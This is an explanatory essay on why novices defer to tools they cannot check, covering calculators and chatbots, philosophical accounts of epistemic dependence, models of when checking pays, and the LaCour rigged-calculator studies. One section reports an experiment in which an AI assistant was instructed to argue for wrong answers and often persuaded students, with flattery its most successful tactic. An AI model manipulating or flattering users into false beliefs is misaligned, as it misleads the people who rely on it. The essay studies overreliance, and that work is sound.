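# How novices come to defer to AI, and what the calculator debates predict

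## What does it mean to defer to a tool you cannot check?

A pupil types 1994 minus 1942 into a calculator, sees 60, and writes it down. The right answer is 52. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed a calculator to add 15% to certain results and had college students use it for this subtraction.

People who are still learning a subject often use tools whose answers they cannot judge. Pocket calculators brought this problem into schools in the 1970s, and teachers, parents and researchers have argued ever since about how they affect children's arithmetic. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) now raise the same problem in nearly every school subject and in much paid work. The long record on calculators is one of the few places to look for evidence of whether people notice when such a tool is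 wrong. Interpreting that record requires a few distinctions, because people use the word "trust" to mean several different things.

### Deference, reliance, trust and checking

A novice is someone who does not yet know enough about a subject to judge an answer in it unaided. Deference means accepting an answer because of its source, without judging the answer. Reliance is broader and means acting on an answer for any reason. The pupil could have worked out that 1942 to 1992 is fifty years and that two more make 52. If the display had then shown 52 and she had copied it down, she would have relied on the calculator without deferring to it.

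In *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which trust encourages but other factors can prevent. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it because she doesn't have time to switch it on.

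People can also rely on a tool without trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts Richard Holton's point that relying on something only requires planning around its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. A student in an exam whose only calculator has a sticky key may rely on it in this way. Many philosophers go further and hold that nobody trusts a tool at all. Annette Baier argues that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford entry gives the example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner when it breaks but does not betray her, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats chairs and the weather in the same way. Researchers on automation mostly ignore this restriction, and Lee and See's sense of trust is the useful one for calculators and chatbots.

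Checking means doing something that could show the answer to be wrong. People who trust a tool usually don't check it, though a bookkeeper who trusts her software may still re-add a column because the firm's rules require it. Whether something counts as a check depends on the fault. Retyping a calculation can catch a typing mistake but not a faulty calculator. In the experiment by LaCour and colleagues, students could retype the subtraction as often as they liked and the calculator would show 60 every time.

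Overreliance is accepting a tool's answer when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) pairs it with underreliance, the rejection of correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and that people rely on tools to save time or effort as well as out of trust. So an experimenter who counts accepted wrong answers measures overreliance but may learn little about trust. A questionnaire about trust, in turn, may show little about how often people accept wrong answers.

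### Why deferring can be reasonable

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives the classic argument against being quick to call the pupil lazy. He starts from things he believes without having the evidence, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

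Suppose that A has investigated a claim and has evidence for it. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even though B's reasons are evidence about A and learning of A's work adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may be unable to repeat the investigation, assess its results or even understand them. Hardwig reasons that if such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be too, and people would become less rational the more their culture knew. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred.

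Specialists also rely on work they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams measured some 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig's A has conducted an inquiry, but a calculator has not. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, note that people do not usually treat calculators, clocks and maps as authorities in the way they treat experts. Trust in such tools rests on their design and calibration, and most of all on experience of using them. These are still reasons to believe what a tool shows, and for calculators they are very good ones. The pupil has seen hundreds of correct answers and perhaps never a wrong one.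 If she then believes a wrong answer, she has good reasons for a false belief, which Hardwig grants is possible.

Some philosophers hold that you should defer to an authority completely, letting its verdict replace your own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the case for applying this view to AI. The argument is that if a source has a track record of reliably doing better than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. For example, suppose a tool answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a novice answers 60% correctly, with their errors independent. They will disagree on 41% of questions, and the tool will be right in 38 of every 41 disagreements.

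Lange nevertheless rejects replacement, partly because people who stop using their own judgement may lose it. On the alternative view, the AI's answer is one strong reason among others, and the user should hold back from accepting it if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not take into account. This seems right for a doctor reading a scan. For a novice, the two views are nearly the same, since she has few reasons of her own to weigh against the AI's answer and often will not know where the validated field ends.

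### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig's layperson still has to find the right person to defer to. On his account, she can ask other experts for a ranking and refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, but she can do little else. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought this too bleak because it seemed to leave her trusting blindly. In *Experts* (2001), he asks what a novice can do when two apparent experts contradict each other and she has no opinion in the field that she is prepared to use to judge between them.

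A novice can listen to two experts argue, although she won't understand most of what they say. Goldman thinks she may still learn something from how they respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that smooth talkers can fake this.

She can also count heads, and here Goldman's warning is mathematical. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. The weight of their joint opinion is the ratio between the probability of their both believing H if it is true and the probability of their both believing it if it is false:

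P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

Suppose each expert believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The first factor is then 4. If Y worked independently, the second factor is also 4, the product is 16, and a novice who began at 50% should move to about 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, the second factor is 1 and the novice should stop at 80%. The same would be true if a thousand disciples repeated X's belief. Retyping a sum into a rigged calculator is a clear case of this kind of repetition, since the second 60 was certain to follow the first. David Coady disputes the general principle in *When experts disagree*. He agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

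A credential reflects agreement among experts, because examiners award degrees to people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A bias shared across a whole field will therefore affect its degrees too. Hardwig raises a different objection, that a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist has only lengthened the chain of people she depends on.

Outsiders can find signs of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Hardwig observes that such facts matter more to laypeople than to specialists, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

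Goldman considers track records the most promising evidence a novice has of expertise. She can sometimes learn which past answers were right, because some questions become easy with time. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can tell this without acquiring it herself. She can recognize a mechanic's expertise in the same way, by seeing that the repairs work.

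A novice has little besides a tool's track record to judge it by. She will seldom see two calculators give different answers. The record helps only when she learns whether the answers were right. If nobody marks her homework, a wrong answer will look to her exactly like a right one.

### When checking pays

Even someone who can check has other things to do. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that checking reveals the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

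p × d × L > c

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, each missed error costs $100, and checking takes $2 worth of time. An expert who would spot 80% of errors (d = 0.8) saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4 by checking, which is more than $2, so she should check. A novice who would spot 15% (d = 0.15) saves only $0.75 and should not. The break-even point is d = 0.4. Checking would be worthwhile for the novice only if the tool were wrong more than about 13% of the time or an error cost more than about $267.

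*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model from the same parts, in which a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking and has to redo the task if she finds an error. The value of catching an error therefore rises with her chance of doing the task correctly and falls with the effort of redoing it. A novice is less likely to notice an error, and also less likely to be able to fix it if she does.

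*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on an AI when checking its output took more effort, and adds that novices appear especially vulnerable. Lack and colleagues cite a figure that under 1% of people shown one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it. That figure is hard to interpret, because readers who already knew the answer or did not much care would not click either.

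Not checking may therefore be sensible for each novice, but it leaves every error in place. If a thousand novices each get one answer from the tool above, 50 answers will be wrong, and if nobody checks, all 50 errors will go unnoticed. If everyone checked, they would catch seven or eight errors, saving $750 at a cost of $2,000, so they are right not to check if the only loss is the $100 per error. But suppose each error also costs the novice's employer and its customers another $900. A check is then worth $7.50 to everyone together, which is more than the $2 it costs, but still only $0.75 to her. Huang and colleagues derive the same conflict in general form, showing that workers who are poor at detecting errors can rationally delegate too much and check too little, which harms the institution even when the workers are neither lazy nor biased. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts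 a similar outcome across whole sectors, with firms deploying AI without expert oversight on any task that costs more to verify than their budget allows.

More errors can get through with a more accurate tool. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the expert's gain from checking drops to $1.60 and she should stop. When she checked, she missed one error in five, so one wrong answer in every hundred got through. Once she stops checking, two in every hundred get through.

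The inequality leaves out the value of practice, which matters a great deal to learners. It values a check only by its effect on the current answer, and the model of Huang and colleagues likewise takes each task separately. But a pupil who estimates 1994 minus 1942 before looking at the display is also practising, which may raise her d for every later sum. The check could therefore be worth making even when it isn't worthwhile for the current answer alone.

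Researchers can measure whether a tool raises or lowers that ability if they test people both with the tool and without it. In an aided test, people can use the tool. For example, 97.5% of the students whom LaCour and colleagues gave a working calculator got 1994 minus 1942 right. An unaided test might set the same subtraction with pencil and paper only. To compare results across different tests, researchers use the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). If one class averages 75 and another 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. A class that learns with calculators could score half a standard deviation higher than another class on the aided test but lower on the unaided one.

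## How do learners come to trust answers they cannot judge?

A pupil who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can see that her calculator gets it right, and she will probably expect it to get 7,213 × 8,467 right too. Much of people's trust in tools seems to grow this way, as they judge the answers they can check and expect similar accuracy from the rest. Small children do the same with people. They prefer to learn from informants who have been accurate before, a habit psychologists call selective trust. According to *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, children may form a general impression of an informant, or they may reason about what that informant is likely to know.

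### A good record on easy questions

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested whether the habit extends to machines. They showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five either a robot or an adult naming familiar objects, correctly for some children and wrongly for others. The same robot or adult then named objects the children had never seen. At every age, children accepted new names from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. Younger children, but not older ones, trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot.

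Trusting a source about new objects because it was right about familiar ones is sound if the two abilities go together, as they usually do in people and calculators but often don't in chatbots. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the successes may rely on it for all her mathematics. They collected 18,972 cases in which people saw how a model had answered one question and then predicted how it would do on another. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's predictions about the second. But where mistakes had serious consequences, people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models from short interactions.

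People also carry their impression of an AI between quite different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each. People who ended a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate than others did began the next task expecting 3 to 4 points more. Some carry-over is reasonable, since it was the same system. But people then corrected their expectations only about half as fast as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence) prescribes, so an impression formed on grammar could last well into the travel planning.

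*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared how an AI assistant's track record affects people who learn which answers were right and people who don't. The researchers gave undergraduates 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In the first experiment the students got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing, so they were novices on these questions. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that had been instructed to argue for a given answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how many students it persuaded on that last question. In the first two rows, the student had felt unsure about the question. In the last two, the student had answered it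 correctly and with great confidence, so the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Last question | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, students learned the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, students learned the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

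When students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Students' trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they learned of errors. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to gain trust as the assistant proved reliable.

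### Endorsement by adults and institutions

Young children also start out trusting voice assistants. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged four to six whom they would rather ask about such things as why it rains. Of these, 143 chose between a voice assistant, such as Alexa or Siri, and another child, and 167 chose between the voice assistant and a teacher at their school. In both groups, most children chose the voice assistant before hearing any answer.

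An experimenter then read out an explanation from each source, one of them circular ("It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet"). Most children still sided with the device. When the rival was another child, whether the device's explanation was circular had no detectable effect on their choice. When the rival was a teacher, the quality of the explanations mattered more, and children who sided with the teacher mostly did so when the teacher's explanation was better. The comparison was slightly unfair to the humans, because the children knew the device's brand, while the teacher was a picture of someone they didn't know.

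Haber and colleagues suggest that this early trust comes partly from watching adults, who often ask such devices questions in front of children but rarely evaluate the answers aloud. A parent who asks about the weather and then fetches an umbrella has endorsed the device without meaning to. Descriptions of a device can also affect trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, an experimenter showed children pictures of robots and said which mental capacities each had. The children rated robots described as having any kind of mind as better sources of knowledge than a control robot. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which adults, too, relied more on a system when researchers described it as more accurate.

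Pupils may well trust their own teacher more than the strangers who gave these descriptions. Her endorsement adds evidence if she has tested the tool on questions like those her pupils will ask. But if she trusts it because everyone else seems to, she is like the disciples in Goldman's argument about counting experts, and her pupils learn nothing new from her endorsement.

### Fluent and confident answers

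*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Most had no expertise in the subjects, so they had little besides the text to judge by. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the effect concerns readers, and there is no obvious reason for it to have disappeared.

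Expressed confidence is a useful cue if it varies with accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues had the model's explanations open with words that matched its internal confidence, such as an admission of doubt when it assigned its answer a low probability, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Children begin to weigh other people's confidence by about age eight, Carolyn Baer and colleagues found in a detective game with 92 children aged five to ten (PsyPost, *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8*).

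Children reward detail even earlier. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* compares a speaker who states only tautologies, which cannot be false, with one who makes informative claims the children cannot check. When the two then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children preferred the informative speaker, on some measures at age four and on all by five. This preference makes sense with people, who mostly keep quiet about what they don't know, but a chatbot can supply detail on any subject, whether or not the detail is right.

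Warmth also increases trust, especially among younger pupils, according to *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026). The children in the study also trusted a chatbot more if it kept to its field, drew on a known source, and let them test it. Some would call a chatbot trustworthy if it was meant to give wrong answers and did so reliably.

Jones and colleagues measured how much conversation adds to persuasion by showing some students only a statement of which answer was supposedly correct, with no argument. When students were confident and right, the statement alone persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

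A learner may also mistake a good explanation for her own understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) proposes that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or just read a fluent one. If this is right, fluency raises a novice's trust both in the tool and in her own ability to judge it.

### Saved effort

Saving effort is a reason to stop examining an answer, though not a reason to believe it. The clearest sign of this in the experiments of Jones and colleagues is that the people who best resisted persuasion scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. People may also misjudge how much they save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which compares easy and difficult versions of twelve kinds of task, concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy versions.

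*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that people may accept answers quickly to manage their time, not because they trust the tool. But the habit can lead to trust later, because each answer that a student accepts without checking, and that nobody later contradicts, looks like another time the tool was right.

### Answers that fit what the learner already believes

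Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, varied separately how often an adviser was right and how often the adviser agreed with the participant. When participants got no feedback, the trust they reported followed agreement rather than accuracy, although accuracy had some effect on how they used the advice. Agreement influenced participants even when they got feedback.

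People who know a subject well can learn a lot about a tool from how often it agrees with them. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the user and the tool make their errors independently. An expert who is right 95% of the time will agree with an equally accurate tool on about 90% of questions and with a tool that guesses on 50%, a difference that is easy to notice. A novice who is right 60% of the time will agree with the accurate tool on 59% of questions and with the guessing tool on 50%, a difference she could easily miss. If a misconception makes her right only 40% of the time, she will agree with the accurate tool on 41% of questions and with the guessing tool on 50%, so she would choose the guessing tool if she went by agreement.

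People also find it reassuring when a tool's parts agree with each other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studies AI advice based on several kinds of data, such as text and images, where users see separately what each kind suggests. People relied on the advice more when the different kinds of data agreed, although this agreement carried no information about whether the advice was correct.

### Why people miss rare errors

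Pilots and plant operators faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency, in which people check a machine less after it has performed well for a while. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so they attend to the tasks where they think they are needed. A student writing an essay against a deadline is in much the same position.

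*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this research and notes that two effects combine. People check a machine less as its failure rate drops. People watching for a signal also detect a smaller share of signals when these are rare, and they do worse the longer they watch.

Some of this would happen even to a user whose attention never wavered. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, shows why. Suppose that every answer strikes the user as more or less odd, that wrong answers on average seem odder by D standard deviations, and that she objects when the oddness passes a threshold t. If errors are rare, most odd-looking answers will in fact be right, so she should demand more oddness before objecting. With normally distributed impressions, an error rate of e, and equal costs for a missed error and a false alarm, the best threshold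 is

t = D/2 + ln((1 − e)/e) / D

measured from the average right answer. An expert with D = 2 should then catch 84% of errors when half the answers are wrong, 46% when one in ten is wrong, and 10% when one in a hundred is. A novice with D = 1 should catch 69%, about 4% and practically none. If missing an error costs much more than a false alarm, the threshold comes down and she catches more, but rare errors remain the harder ones to catch.

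The third row of the table above shows a recent test of how seeing an assistant proved right affects students' trust in it. After students had seen the assistant proved right four times, it argued against something they knew, and two thirds of them gave up the correct answer. Of the students who had the same four conversations without learning that the assistant was right, 38% did.

Other experiments link trust more directly to missed errors. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the correlation between users' trust and their overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks, but users with low trust rejected more of the AI's correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* reports that when a chatbot was wrong, users who trusted it more answered correctly less often, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

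### When people abandon a tool that errs

A well-known body of research finds that people sometimes drop an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It conflicts with the evidence so far, which suggests that people forgive machines too much. Researchers have also found a preference for algorithms over human judgement, which they call algorithm appreciation.

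Visible mistakes can sharply lower people's ratings of an AI system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated a system that spotted everyone on the track at about 95. The rating fell to 56 when the system missed someone who was easy to see, even if the mistake seemed plausible, and to around 70 when the person it missed was barely visible.

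Trust depends on the kind of error as well as the number. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. After errors of the second kind, parents' belief in the chatbot's performance dropped 80% further than after errors of the first kind, and 39% chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49%.

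Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a milder reaction. They showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams and getting one, three or five of them wrong. They then asked how much people would pay to use it for a task that earned 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If people had expected the success rates they had just seen, using the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people undervalued the most accurate tool, but between one error and five their bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain some of their caution.

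The same person can show both aversion and overreliance, because she becomes averse to a tool only when she notices its errors. A novice notices mostly the absurd errors, so she may give up a good tool over a silly answer and keep a worse one whose mistakes look plausible.

### How unnoticed errors inflate trust

Let e be the share of a tool's answers that are wrong, and d the user's detection rate, the share of those wrong answers that she notices. She then knows of errors in e × d of all answers and takes the rest to be right. To her the tool's reliability appears to be

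1 − e × d

Consider a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. In 200 answers it makes 20 errors. A novice who notices 15% of them sees 3, so the tool appears to be 98.5% reliable. An expert who notices 80% sees 16, so it appears to be 92% reliable. Both overrate it, but the novice rates it as highly as the expert would rate a tool that was wrong less than 2% of the time. Further use won't correct the novice's estimate, which will still be about 98.5% after 10,000 answers, though she will be surer of it.

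The expert's trust isn't stable either. If she decides that 92% apparent reliability is good enough to check only half the answers, she catches only 40% of the errors. The tool then appears 96% reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

Jones and colleagues asked students afterwards to rate how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 to 7. Students who had learned the correct answers rated the always-right assistant 3.0, the half-right one 4.6 and the always-wrong one 5.6. Students without feedback rated them 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. As the formula predicts, unnoticed errors made the bad assistants look better, and the always-wrong assistant looked no worse than the half-right one.

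A single value of d obscures the difference between easy and hard questions. Suppose a pupil asks 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The tool makes one error on the easy questions, which she notices, and eight on the hard ones, none of which she notices. She has seen one error in a hundred answers, most of them to easy questions, and may expect the same error rate on the next hard question, where the tool has a 40% chance of being wrong.

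Novices also often discover errors they missed at first, when a teacher marks the homework or the program crashes, and the formula leaves this out. If the novice later discovers a share r of the errors she missed, the apparent reliability becomes 1 − e × (d + (1 − d) × r). For the novice above, discovering half of them would lower the tool's apparent reliability from 98.5% to about 94%, close to the expert's figure. But she has to connect the bad mark with the tool, and a low grade on an essay may have many causes.

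False alarms lower the tool's apparent reliability. If the novice also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers, the tool will appear to be only 94% reliable. She may also blame herself when a result looks odd, since with a chatbot it is often unclear whether the problem is the answer or how she phrased the question. People also arrive with expectations from other tasks and other people, and they revise them slowly.

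Warnings from others could in principle lower a learner's trust before she notices an error, but general warnings may not do much. The students in the experiments with conversations had all read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. When they got no feedback and were unsure of the answer, 89% still ended up agreeing with an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

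## Do people notice when a calculator is wrong?

Researchers can measure how often people notice a tool's mistakes by deliberately adding errors, called seeded errors, to its output. LaCour and colleagues did this in three studies with 482 American undergraduates, who worked through arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator.

### A calculator that added 15%

The 240 students in the first study, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. Each had six problems to solve with a calculator. For half the students, the calculator always worked. For the other 120, it added 15% to the results of the third and fifth problems, so they had time to get used to it and never saw two wrong answers in a row. For the third problem, 1994 minus 1942, it showed 60 instead of 52. For the fifth, 6,766 divided by 12, it showed 648 instead of 563.83.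 Some students saw only the numbers, while others had to work out a grandmother's age or the price of one college credit hour from a short story.

The researchers judged suspicion mainly by what students did. A student "overrode" the calculator if she typed the whole problem, saw the wrong answer and entered the right one. She "re-checked" if she typed the problem at least twice. Either counted as suspicion on that problem. Among the 120 students with a working calculator, only two retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division, so retyping was a good sign that something had looked odd.

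Twenty of the 94 students who used the rigged calculator for the subtraction showed suspicion (21%), as did 8 of the 109 who used it for the division (7%). The combined rate is 14%, close to the 15% of the imaginary novice who was better off not checking. The actual detection rate may be lower, because a student who retyped the sum and then entered 60 anyway still counted as suspicious. Only four of the 120 students mentioned any suspicion at the end, though the researchers had asked only for general feedback, not about the calculator.

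Both errors were easy to catch for anyone who checked. The answer to 1994 minus 1942 has to end in 2, and 6,766 divided by 12 has to be below 600, because 12 times 600 is 7,200. But LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated the answer before calculating and seldom evaluated the result afterwards. They therefore think people mostly notice an error only when the answer happens to catch their attention, and they call the point at which it does the "passive threshold".

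### Larger and stranger errors

Perhaps an answer that is 15% too high doesn't look strange enough to notice. The researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 people, and only the largest made people much more suspicious. So in the second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, the calculator's answers were 120% too high. It now gave the grandmother's age as 114 and the price of a credit hour as about $1,240. At that price the student would have paid nearly $15,000 for her 12 credit hours, but the problem gave her total bill as $6,766.

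The second study also included two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator showed −9 × −7 as −63, and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of 0.9 cannot be more than 0.9. The researchers expected students to notice these errors more readily than answers that were merely too large.

The third study repeated the second with 122 students and added a reward, a $5 gift card for each of 12 students from the top 15% of performers. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator for a problem became suspicious. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, which do not always match the percentages printed for the third study.

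| Problem | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, with reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

In the second and third studies together, students showed suspicion at 39% of the wrong answers they saw, a low rate given that one of those answers made a grandmother 114 years old. They were no quicker to notice answers that broke a rule than answers that were too large. LaCour and colleagues think the difficulty of the problem mattered more, since students usually noticed more errors on the subtraction than on the division. That seems likely, but the problems always came in the same order, so it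 is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of position.

### What made students suspicious

Students with higher numeracy, or measured skill in understanding and using numbers, were more likely to become suspicious. The researchers measured it with 28 questions on such things as fractions, probability and risk. In the first study, each extra point on this test multiplied the odds of suspicion by about 1.2. A student who scored one standard deviation higher, about 4.5 points, therefore had odds about

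e^(0.20 × 4.5) ≈ 2.5

times as high. If the lower-scoring student had a 20% chance of becoming suspicious, the higher-scoring one would have a 38% chance. In the second study the same difference in numeracy multiplied the odds by about 1.7.

Numeracy did not predict whether students used the calculator, and only three of the 482 students did all six of the original problems without it. More numerate students apparently used it about as often as less numerate ones, and so saw about as many wrong answers, but they caught more of them.

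The stories made no detectable difference in the first study, but in the second they multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight, probably because the first study's wrong answer, 60, is an ordinary age for a grandmother and the second's, 114, is not. A comparison across the studies supports this explanation. Raising the error from 15% to 120% did not by itself make students significantly more suspicious, and the increase came from problems that had a story. Students who saw only the numbers seem to have found 114 little stranger than 60 as the answer to 1994 minus 1942. With a story, a student can judge the answer by what she knows about grandmothers, even if she has no feel for the subtraction. But this evidence comes from just two problems, and a story about something unfamiliar would presumably help less.

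In the first study, researchers made some students wait four seconds for each answer, hoping the delay would prompt them to start working it out themselves. These students were no more suspicious than the rest.

The reward made students try harder, and they scored about half a standard deviation higher on the numeracy questions than students in the first two studies. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study. This suggests that lack of effort isn't the only reason students miss errors. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had assigned the reward at random within one study, and we can learn little from a chance of winning $5 about how people behave when they could lose their job over a mistake.

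On the problems after the subtraction, students who had become suspicious used the calculator about as often as students who had noticed nothing. People who see an algorithm make a mistake sometimes abandon it, but these students may not have thought the calculator had made one. Someone who gets a strange result from a calculator usually suspects that she pressed the wrong key.

Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported a researcher's view that students mistake the benefits of technology for an increase in their own ability. The three studies did not test this, since nobody asked the students how good they thought they were. Other research suggests that people often accept a calculator's answer because they doubt their own.

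### Noticing a conflict and blaming yourself

People who work out an answer themselves can see when a calculator disagrees, but they still have to decide which answer is wrong. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 study in which Robert Reys and three colleagues wired a calculator to give incorrect answers and told good estimators, both students and adults, to check their estimates with it. The estimators usually accepted the calculator's wrong answers and assumed that their own estimates were mistaken.

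According to Volkova (2005), in *Characterizing Middle School Students' Thinking in Estimation*, Reys and his colleagues gave a 55-question estimation test to more than 1,200 students in grades 7 to 12 and to some adults, then chose 59 good estimators to interview. The good estimators gave up estimates they had made, whereas most of the students in Louisiana probably had no estimate to compare with the calculator's display. Teaching people to estimate may therefore not be enough unless they also learn when to trust their estimates.

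LaCour and colleagues took the idea of a rigged calculator from this line of research. They also cite Glasgow and Reys's *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998), which used one to find out how far highly numerate people defer to calculators.

In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene asked 111 students at four American high schools to imagine that they had solved a problem on their own, checked it on a graphing calculator and got a different answer. The students were taking Advanced Placement calculus, a college-level course. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 would trust their own work, and 12 would trust neither until they had found the mistake.

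Many students on both sides were thinking about human error. Of the 60 who chose the calculator, 36 mentioned careless mistakes in written work. Of the 39 who chose their own answer, 18 mentioned careless mistakes in using the calculator, such as pressing the wrong button. Thirteen of those who chose the calculator also mentioned its strengths. *Deciding What to Trust*, by the same researchers, quotes one such reply, "we can make math errors but the calculator doesn't." One student would try to change the written work until it matched the calculator's answer.

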